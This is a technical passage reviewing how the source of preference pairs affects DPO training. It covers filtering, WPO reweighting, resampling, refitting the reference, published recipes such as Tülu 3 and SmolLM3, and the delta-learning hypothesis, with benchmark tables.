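The starting model wrote every response in these datasets, so distance from the reference can't explain the benefit. A perplexity filter based on the model's own samples would have kept about nine in ten of the pairs, regardless of quality. In public data, distant responses may also be bad ones, so a distance filter that seems to help there may do so by removing bad responses.

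In another experiment, closer to practice, Morimura and colleagues took a quarter of their responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which they treated as high-quality, and generated the rest with a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. The table gives averages over three runs, with the starting model's reward set to zero.

| Data | Method | Gold reward | Win rate against the starting model (GPT-4o) |
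|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | DPO | 1.42 | 54.3% |
| Helpful | Filtered DPO | 1.94 | 62.8% |
| Harmless | DPO | 2.66 | 89.1% |
| Harmless | Filtered DPO | 3.20 | 94.4% |

The gold reward model also labelled the generated pairs, so the GPT-4o win rates, which improve by 8.5 and 5.3 points, are more independent evidence. The main comparisons again lack a run with random dropping. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, filtered DPO could also train for up to twice as many epochs as ordinary DPO, which partly makes up for the shrinking dataset but adds a second difference between the methods.

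Filtering by quality needs a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid, and a new response to every remaining prompt in each epoch. Smaller reward models worked better in these experiments, and requiring the new response to win by a margin before dropping a pair generally worsened the results.

### What dropping can remove

A distance filter is most likely to reject the text that the model needs most help to produce. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs teach a model to admit that it doesn't know something, which the reference almost never does. If the filter rejects 400 of those pairs and 500 ordinary ones, it removes only 9% of the dataset. But the share of pairs that teach the missing behaviour falls from 5% to 1.1%, and the model may not learn it at all.

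No published trial measures this loss for a perplexity filter. The nearest evidence is Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, which dropped pairs by their safety labels. Dropping pairs with two safe responses made the model safer but much less helpful. The preference label in those pairs recorded only which response was more helpful, so dropping them removed most of the information about helpfulness.

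Separate limits for each task type, as in Kutalev and Markoff's filter, keep whole tasks from disappearing, but not a rare behaviour within a task. A simple precaution is to group the pairs by what they are supposed to teach and, before training, compare the share of each group that the filter removes. If one group loses far more than the rest, it is probably in the dataset because its pairs are far from the reference policy.

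### Weighting pairs by likelihood

Reweighting is a softer version of dropping. In weighted preference optimisation (WPO), Zhou and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by the consistency weights of its two responses:

$$\ell_{\text{WPO}}=w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}$$

Training recomputes the weights as the policy changes but treats them as constants when computing gradients, so the model can't lower its loss by making them smaller. A pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, so it is 0.81 if both are 0.9 and 0.36 if both are 0.6. A distant pair thus has a bit less than half the influence of a pair sampled from the policy, and every pair keeps some influence.

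Zhou and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback's original pairs, running each combination of model and method five times. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 9.5 | 38.9 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 20.6 | 30.2 |
| Mistral 7B | WPO | 24.4 | 32.6 |
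| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 26.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 28.2 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WPO | 33.8 | 72.0 |

WPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 and 5.6 points, well outside the variation between runs. This makes it one of the better-supported remedies, since the data and labels stay the same and only the weights on the preference pairs change. But both methods lowered scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and WPO lowered them further for Llama-3.

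Normalising the likelihoods helped somewhat. On Mistral, the win rate was 22.0 with raw per-token likelihoods, 23.0 with likelihoods divided by the top token's probability, and 24.4 with the default consistency weight. The methods that weighted the model's own samples more equally had higher win rates.

Weighting also reduces the total loss, which could act like a lower learning rate. A run with the same weights shuffled among the pairs would control for this. Two results from Zhou and colleagues make this explanation less likely. When they trained Mistral for five epochs with each method, DPO's best score at any epoch was below WPO's, and DPO declined sharply after two epochs while WPO held steady.

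They then tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Weights from the rejected response did about as well as the full method, while weights from the chosen response did worse than the full method and, in most settings, worse than unweighted DPO. The benefit therefore comes mainly from concentrating on pairs whose rejected response the policy might plausibly generate, rather than from uneven weights as such.

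This result fits poorly with the theory that probability moves to other responses when an unlikely chosen response is paired with a likely rejected one. Weighting by the rejected response worked well, even though it favours pairs with a likely rejected response and ignores how unlikely the chosen one is. The result fits better with the idea that DPO is most useful when it corrects mistakes the model actually makes. Weights from the chosen response may also favour ordinary answers over good ones, which would cancel some of the benefit.

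WPO also raised win rates with other losses, from 25.0 to 29.4 with IPO, from 21.5 to 21.9 with SimPO and from 14.9 to 21.1 with KTO. Other people had trained and released the SimPO and KTO baseline models, so those two comparisons are less controlled.

### The missing ratio

Zhou and colleagues present their weights as a way to simulate on-policy training. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that the weights leave out half of the correction. To make data from a source μ behave like data from the policy, the standard method, importance weighting, divides by the probability that the source gave to the responses:

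$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

For example, suppose the source produces response A 40% of the time and response B 1% of the time, while the policy produces them 40% and 4% of the time. The dataset contains A forty times as often as B, but the policy produces A only ten times as often. The correct weights are 1 for A and 4 for B, which bring the ratio back to ten to one. Weighting by the policy's probability alone favors A by another factor of ten, making the ratio four hundred to one, which is further from the policy's own output than the unweighted data.

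The policy's probability is a correct weight only if the source was equally likely to write every response. The derivation of WPO leaves this condition implicit. It supposes that we draw pairs from the policy and keep those in the dataset, whose labels are known. But a pair is more likely to be in the dataset if the source often writes it, so the selection still depends on the source's probabilities.

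The objection is mathematically correct, but practitioners can seldom act on it because public datasets such as UltraFeedback rarely include the source's probabilities for the responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that WPO's assumption may be reasonable when the source is unknown.

Even with a known source, the exact ratio is almost unusable for long text. If the policy's log-probability for a 300-token response is only 0.1 nats per token higher than the source's, the ratio for that response is $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$. A handful of pairs would determine the whole gradient. To avoid this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the ratio to the power 0.001 in their language experiments, which turns $10^{13}$ into 1.03, and then flatten it a little more, so very little correction remains.

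Their own method uses these weights to retrain the reward model in PPO, so it does not test DPO directly. Its results suggest that most of its gain came from penalising drift from a more recent policy, rather than from the weights. In single runs of a 1B model on summarisation, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons with the dataset's summaries. Penalising drift in this way, with no change to the reward model, raised this to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model gave 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

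Ackermann and colleagues also compared WPO with DPO. The table gives win rates against each dataset's own responses, computed with the reward model that labelled the training pairs.

| Task | Model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Summarisation | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 |
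| Chat | Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 |

The paper calls WPO's improvement over DPO consistent, but WPO is ahead in only three of the six rows, and the average difference is 0.1 points. Only the first row is an average of several runs.

The starting model generated these pairs, so at the first step the policy and the source are identical and the correct ratio is exactly 1 for every pair. WPO therefore had almost nothing to correct, and it produced almost no gain on average. On UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses, it gained 4 to 6 points. This contrast is what we would expect if WPO helps by reducing the influence of distant pairs, though the models, tasks and judges also differ.

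### Resampling and the need for new labels

Replacing the responses removes most of the distance at once, but the new responses need new labels. Kutalev and Markoff's set of 11,000 pairs sampled from their own model required at least 33,000 human judgements, not counting those on pairs without a unanimous label. They developed the perplexity filter because they kept releasing new versions of the model, and each would have needed a new set.

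A reward model trained on existing data is the cheap alternative, but theirs shows how it can fail. They trained it on human-labelled responses from models such as GPT-4, Llama and Mistral, and balanced the data so that the better response was the longer one in half the pairs. They compared its choices with people's on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from their own model. Its accuracy, averaged over the ten task types, was as follows.

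| Test pairs | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses | 80% | 67% |
| Own samples | 66% | 46% |

Accuracy fell in all ten task types, for both longer and shorter responses. When people preferred the shorter of two responses sampled from the policy, the reward model was slightly less accurate than chance, so DPO on its labels would probably have taught the policy to write longer answers. An earlier version of the reward model had matched people's preferences on only 56% of pairs sampled from the policy.

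The new labels are worse than the accuracy on the original dataset would suggest. One possible reason is the change in source, and another is that own-sample pairs are harder for any judge, because two responses from one model tend to be closer in quality than responses from two different models.

Poor labels limit what DPO can learn. With random label errors and β = 0.1, the target shift is 22 nats at 90% label accuracy but only 2.4 nats at 56%, by the optimal-margin formula in the earlier discussion of wrongly ranked pairs. Systematic errors, such as a preference for length, are worse, because DPO learns them as if they were real preferences.

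Labels from a language model didn't help Kutalev and Markoff either. In 2024, both GPT-4 and their own 29B model agreed with human labels about half the time. Kutalev and Markoff also asked the 7B model to improve existing responses, so they could use the improved versions as the chosen ones, but people found an improvement in only about half of the cases. Current judges are much stronger, but it is still useful to test them on a few hundred own-sample pairs labeled by people, instead of on the original dataset.

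Another solution avoids judges by generating the responses in a way that determines their labels. In P²-DPO, the model writes the chosen response with a clear view of the image and the rejected one with part of the image erased, or it compares clean and noisy images. Zhang and colleagues used prompts and images from RLHF-V, which also has human-corrected responses to compare against. On AMBER, a benchmark that checks descriptions of images, 36.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses contained a hallucination, meaning something not in the image. DPO on the human corrections lowered this to 34.5%, and P²-DPO lowered it to 26.7%.

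Most of that advantage may come from P²-DPO's additional loss, which rewards the model for relying on the relevant part of the image, rather than from the data. Without this loss, the hallucination rate was 33.1%, in an ablation where the full method scored 29.3% instead of 26.7%. The own-sample pairs alone were therefore only slightly better than the human corrections. Resampling is still preferable in practice because the corrections cost far more to produce.

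Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the human corrections to their distance from the reference policy. Their evidence is a score called implicit preference strength, which is apparently the reference margin in total nats. It averaged −58.5 for the corrections and was positive for both kinds of self-generated pairs. But a margin doesn't measure distance, and an average of −58.5 could mean only that the corrected responses were longer than the originals.

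In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, building new pairs from the model's own samples and a stronger model's answers improved results more than reweighting the original pairs. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five of the model's own samples and one answer from GPT-4 Turbo, had GPT-4 Turbo score all six, and paired a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. Ordinary DPO on these pairs reached 37.9 on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral and 44.2 with Llama-3, compared with 20.6 and 28.2 on the original pairs. The new pairs therefore raised scores by 16 to 17 points, while reweighting the original pairs raised them by 4 to 6.

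The comparison is biased toward the new data because GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels and some of the responses, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge based on the same model. The trained models may have learned that judge's preferences as well as how to give better answers. The new dataset was also smaller, with a slightly different mix of prompts, because it left out those without a suitable pair. Adding WPO to the new pairs gained another 4.1 points for Mistral but only 1.6 for Llama-3. Llama-3 then scored 66.7 on GSM8K, compared with 75.1 after ordinary DPO on the same data.

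### Fitting the reference to the responses first

The last remedy leaves the responses alone and moves the reference towards them. It is close to the original advice of Rafailov and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues (2025) made it the centre of a method for reducing hallucinations:

1. The vision-language model describes an image or answers a question about it.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and makes minimal corrections to the faulty ones.
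3. Supervised fine-tuning, with a small set of added weights instead of the full model, trains the model on the corrected responses and on ground-truth answers.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model and uses it as the reference. The corrected and ground-truth responses are the chosen ones, and the model's original response is the rejected one.

The DPO stage also gives more weight to the sentences that needed correction and adds pairs that contrast the original image with a distorted one. The whole procedure used 4,800 examples.

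LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 23.2% after fine-tuning alone, 22.6% after DPO alone and 11.6% after both. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can't learn chosen responses outside the reference's support. In their account, combining the two works better because fine-tuning makes the corrections likely, and DPO can then learn from them.

That explanation isn't needed to account for these results. Zhang and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 36.4% for the same model on AMBER, which gives a rough baseline. If it applies here, fine-tuning alone left 64% of the original hallucinations and DPO alone left 62%. If the two steps worked independently, together they would leave 40%, a rate of 14.4%. The observed 11.6% is somewhat better, so fine-tuning may have made DPO more effective, but most of the combined gain appears to come from the steps' separate effects. DPO alone also did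 about as well as fine-tuning alone, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DPO can't learn from the unadjusted data.

Fine-tuning on correct answers teaches the model to give correct answers, whether or not it also brings the model closer to the preference data. Xu and colleagues' safety experiment has the same problem, because it also fine-tuned the model on good responses before DPO. A fairer control would fine-tune the model on equally good answers that are not in the preference pairs. If DPO then worked just as well, the benefit would not depend on familiarity with the particular responses in the pairs.

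Refitting also lets the policy drift further from the original model. DPO penalises drift only from the reference, so the drift that occurs while fine-tuning the reference goes unpenalised. Running DPO alone with a smaller β would allow a similar total drift and show whether that extra freedom accounts for the gain. A second run could start from the fine-tuned policy but keep the original model as the reference, to separate the effect of the better starting point from that of the new reference. In that run, some pairs would begin partly saturated. If fine-tuning had already widened a pair's margin by 20 nats, its sigmoid factor at β = 0.1 would start at 0.12 instead of 0.5.

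As noted earlier, refitting the reference can raise the probability it assigns to the chosen responses without correcting how it ranks the responses in each pair. Switching to another existing reference may not correct these rankings either.

Refitting the reference uses the fewest resources of any remedy when the chosen responses are good, because it needs no new labels and discards no data. But fine-tuning raises the probability of every chosen response, including those that won only because the alternative was worse, and DPO then uses the fine-tuned model as the reference the policy should stay close to. This makes refitting the most dangerous remedy when the chosen responses are bad.

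## What published training recipes used

Some developers of openly released models have explained where their preference pairs came from. The sources range from fresh samples of their own models to pairs that two outside models wrote. A release shows that a choice worked well enough to ship, but not that another choice would have been worse, unless the developers also ran an ablation (a second training run with only that choice changed).

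### Fresh pairs for every round

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. After each round, Meta deployed several models, sampled two responses to each prompt from two different models, and had annotators choose between them. The models differed in training data and alignment method, which made the responses more varied. Annotators could also edit the chosen response or prompt the model to improve it, and the edited version then ranked above both originals.

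At most one response in such a pair can come from the checkpoint that DPO starts with. The other comes from a sibling model, so the reference probably assigns it a much higher probability than it would assign a response from an unrelated model.

Meta trained its reward model on all the available preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. This suggests that the team thought older pairs were a problem for DPO in particular. However, the latest pairs presumably also came from better models, so the team may have chosen them for their quality rather than their closeness to the reference policy.

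A later experiment at FAIR, Meta's research lab, gives some support for refreshing the pairs. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training a 3-billion-parameter model, reprints the results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 47.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, and DPO that refreshed the sampling model every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%. Refreshing at every step gave 58.7%, so occasional refreshing was enough. The experiment varied only how often the sampling model was refreshed and did not test Meta's practice of pairing responses from different models.

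### A mixture of own and outside responses

For Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used preference data that combined responses from the Tülu 3 models themselves with responses from other instruction-tuned models (*Tulu 3*, 2024). *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) outlines the procedure. GPT-4o scored responses to about 271,000 prompts, at a cost of about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one, so a Tülu 3 model's own response could be either chosen or rejected.

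Other developers have reused the Tülu 3 pairs to train models that generated none of the responses. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues compared these pairs with four other open preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on Tülu 3's supervised data, then ran DPO on each dataset with the same settings. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code. ORPO here refers to a dataset, not the loss function.

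| Preference dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

Tülu 3's pairs gave the best average for both models, beating the second-best dataset by 1.9 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen. The larger lead for Llama is weak evidence that the pairs did well because they were close to the policy. Close relatives of the Llama model wrote some of the responses, but Qwen-2.5-72B was also among the outside models that Ai2 used, and the datasets differ in size, prompts and labels.

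Code-Preference-Pairs raised both models' scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by about 12 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama lost 9.9 points while Qwen gained 0.3. Distance from the reference policy might explain this difference, but Djuhera and colleagues couldn't test this because they annotated the pairs only with properties that don't depend on the model being trained, such as task type, difficulty, prompt quality and reward.

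Djuhera and colleagues' annotations show how noisy the labels are. In Tülu 3, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, an independent reward model preferred the chosen response in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They then used prompt quality, task type and reward to select pairs from all five datasets. UltraMix, the resulting dataset, is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. Selection can therefore improve a dataset without any measure of likelihood.

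### A strong model's answers against a weak model's

SmolLM3, the model in Hugging Face's playbook, can answer directly or reason at length first. According to the release post, *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face used Tülu 3's preference pairs for direct answers. For reasoning, it used pairs in which Qwen3-32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. SmolLM3 generated none of these responses, and the post describes the stage as off-policy.

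According to the playbook, preference data with reasoning traces did not exist when Hugging Face was developing SmolLM3, so the company generated more than 250,000 Qwen pairs itself. It labelled the larger model's answer in each pair as the preferred one, assuming that answer would reliably be better.

The chosen responses may have been closer to SmolLM3's reference policy than one would expect of another model's writing, because supervised fine-tuning had already included reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, which wrote them. Rafailov and colleagues similarly advise fitting the reference to the chosen responses first. The fine-tuning would have done less to raise the likelihood of Qwen3-0.6B's responses.

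Hugging Face's ablations covered the loss, the learning rate, β and the number of pairs. In a test on instruction-following prompts, preference training with the APO-zero loss raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 points. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. Performance was stable between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs, apart from a drop in reasoning mode beyond 100,000. These runs support having a preference stage, but they don't compare the Qwen responses with SmolLM3's own samples.

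In the β ablation, the best value was 0.1, and a lower one left the model worse than before preference training. A lower β penalizes drift from the reference less in DPO, and APO-zero uses the same implicit reward, so the result probably means that too much drift was harmful, as it was in the speech experiments of Vu and colleagues. Hugging Face instead describes a lower β as keeping the policy closer to the reference, and concludes that matching the preference data matters more than staying close.

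Ai2 adopted strong-against-weak pairs for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the preference data for its reasoning model "high-contrast" and reports that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. That ablation tested whether to include a DPO stage and did not compare sources of pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 team found pairs labelled by model size and pairs labelled by a judge to be complementary, with neither strictly better.

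### The delta-learning hypothesis

Labelling by model size assumes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes. Geng and colleagues call this the delta-learning hypothesis. Fine-tuning on a mediocre response teaches its faults along with its strengths. But in DPO, faults that both responses share should largely cancel, so the model should mainly learn what makes the chosen response better.

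Geng and colleagues first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9, and the table shows the results of training it on responses with fewer.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
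| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The model learned which way the two responses differed and went far beyond either one, turning nearly every word into a heading. This supports the hypothesis, but it is also an example of DPO exaggerating the differences between two responses, as theory predicts.

A second experiment used UltraFeedback after removing all responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. A third experiment used the 8B model's own answers as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs gave an average of 64.3, and reversing the labels gave 63.2. Pairs from weak outside models therefore helped about as much as pairs whose chosen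 responses were the model's own, although the prompts differed and gains of half a point could be partly noise.

The largest test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the checkpoint on which Ai2 had run DPO, and kept Ai2's prompts. Geng and colleagues replaced the responses with pairs from two small models. Instead of using GPT-4o labels, they treated the larger model's response as the preferred one. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

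| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's dataset | Several models | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs, which came from Qwen, matched Tülu 3's dataset, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower (3.98 out of 5 against 4.44). Generating the responses took about 6% as much compute. They also matched Ai2's preference data for OLMo-2-7B, with an average of 55.0 against 54.8.

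Neither Qwen model is the policy. Replacing a dataset that included Tülu samples with pairs written entirely by other models did not reduce performance on average. This doesn't show that distance is harmless, because the Qwen responses may not have been very unlikely under Tülu. Geng and colleagues compared the datasets by length, vocabulary and the similarity between paired responses, none of which measures how likely the reference was to write the responses.

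### Which differences help

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The trained model's score rose with the average quality gap between the two responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they came from a model as good as Tülu.

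That seems to contradict the finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of chosen responses mattered more than the gap. But that comparison used AlpacaEval 2, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged AlpacaEval 2 with ten other tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and code.

Only two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The log-likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell during these runs. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall does more harm when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because training then makes good responses less likely. The small gap in quality between the paired responses may also have made the labels unreliable.

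The difference between chosen and rejected responses can worsen a property that nobody meant to change. Qwen 2.5 3B beats the 1.5B model on general benchmarks but less often resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Tülu's average jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after DPO on pairs of the two models' responses. Training on Tülu 3's dataset also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible.

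Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. It sorts random points into two classes with a vector θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the correct vector. Training makes the student prefer the labels of a better teacher $\theta_c$ over those of a worse teacher $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

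A teacher with 70% accuracy has a cosine of 0.59 with the correct vector, and one with 60% accuracy has a cosine of 0.31. The difference between them has a component of 0.28 towards the correct answer, even if the student is already 80% accurate. The update also contains the teachers' errors, which do harm if they line up with the student's own, but random errors in many dimensions rarely line up. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve this student. Real language models share training data and tendencies, so their errors are not random in this sense.

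Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the tests to reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs from the 7B and 3B versions of s1, a family of reasoning models, without checking whether the answers were correct. The model improved about as much in mathematics as it did when trained on correct and incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. Taking the chosen responses from stronger models hardly changed the mathematics results but steadily improved performance on science and code.

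In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, Nemotron-4B wrote both responses. DPO raised the mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% regardless of which answers were correct, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But the result is awkward for the hypothesis, because if reversed labels also help, some of the gain may not come from the intended difference between the responses. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with Llama's own answers, however, reversing the labels made the model worse.

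### When two generators are not enough

Curci and colleagues tested the approach on more models in October 2026 and got much worse results. They took the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and regenerated the responses with one larger and one smaller model from the same family. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the original dataset raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training it on datasets from a single pair of models lowered that average by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than on the original data.

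Their explanation is that a fixed pair of generators lets the policy identify the author instead of judging the answer. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, tossing a coin when the responses don't differ, will be right with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

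With shares of 70% and 30%, the guess is right 70% of the time, and collecting more pairs doesn't help. When a judge ranks responses from many models, each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the traits typical of one model's responses predict the label less well.

The data fit this account. On school mathematics problems, a classifier using only formatting separated chosen from rejected responses with a score (50 is chance) of 83 for one pair of generators and 100 for another. During DPO, the policy's implicit rewards ranked single-pair data correctly more often than they did the original data, a difference of about 27%, but benchmark performance did not improve by a matching amount.

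Curci and colleagues rule out a mismatch between data and model because OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which Ai2 designed the dataset, also failed to improve. Testing that model controls for the prompts but not for how probable the responses are under the reference policy, and this probability changed when new models wrote the responses. The single-pair datasets replaced both the judge and the original generators, so style is not the only possible cause.

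A better test of the explanation used more generators and no judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the response from the higher tier. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B, but did not rise for Mistral 7B. Diversity therefore recovered some of the loss, but the results stayed well below those from the judged data.

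It is unclear why Geng and colleagues succeeded with single pairs, though length may be part of the reason. In their best dataset, the chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 709 tokens against 777, whereas Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of Curci and colleagues' pairs. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 generators showed no such length bias and their pairs still gave poor results.

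Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on pairs that favored Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's, a pairing that Curci and colleagues also tested, but with reasoning mode turned off. SmolLM3's training data also included Tülu 3's judged pairs, and Olmo 3 likewise combined judged pairs with pairs from two fixed generators. Neither release shows that the fixed-generator pairs would have been enough on their own.
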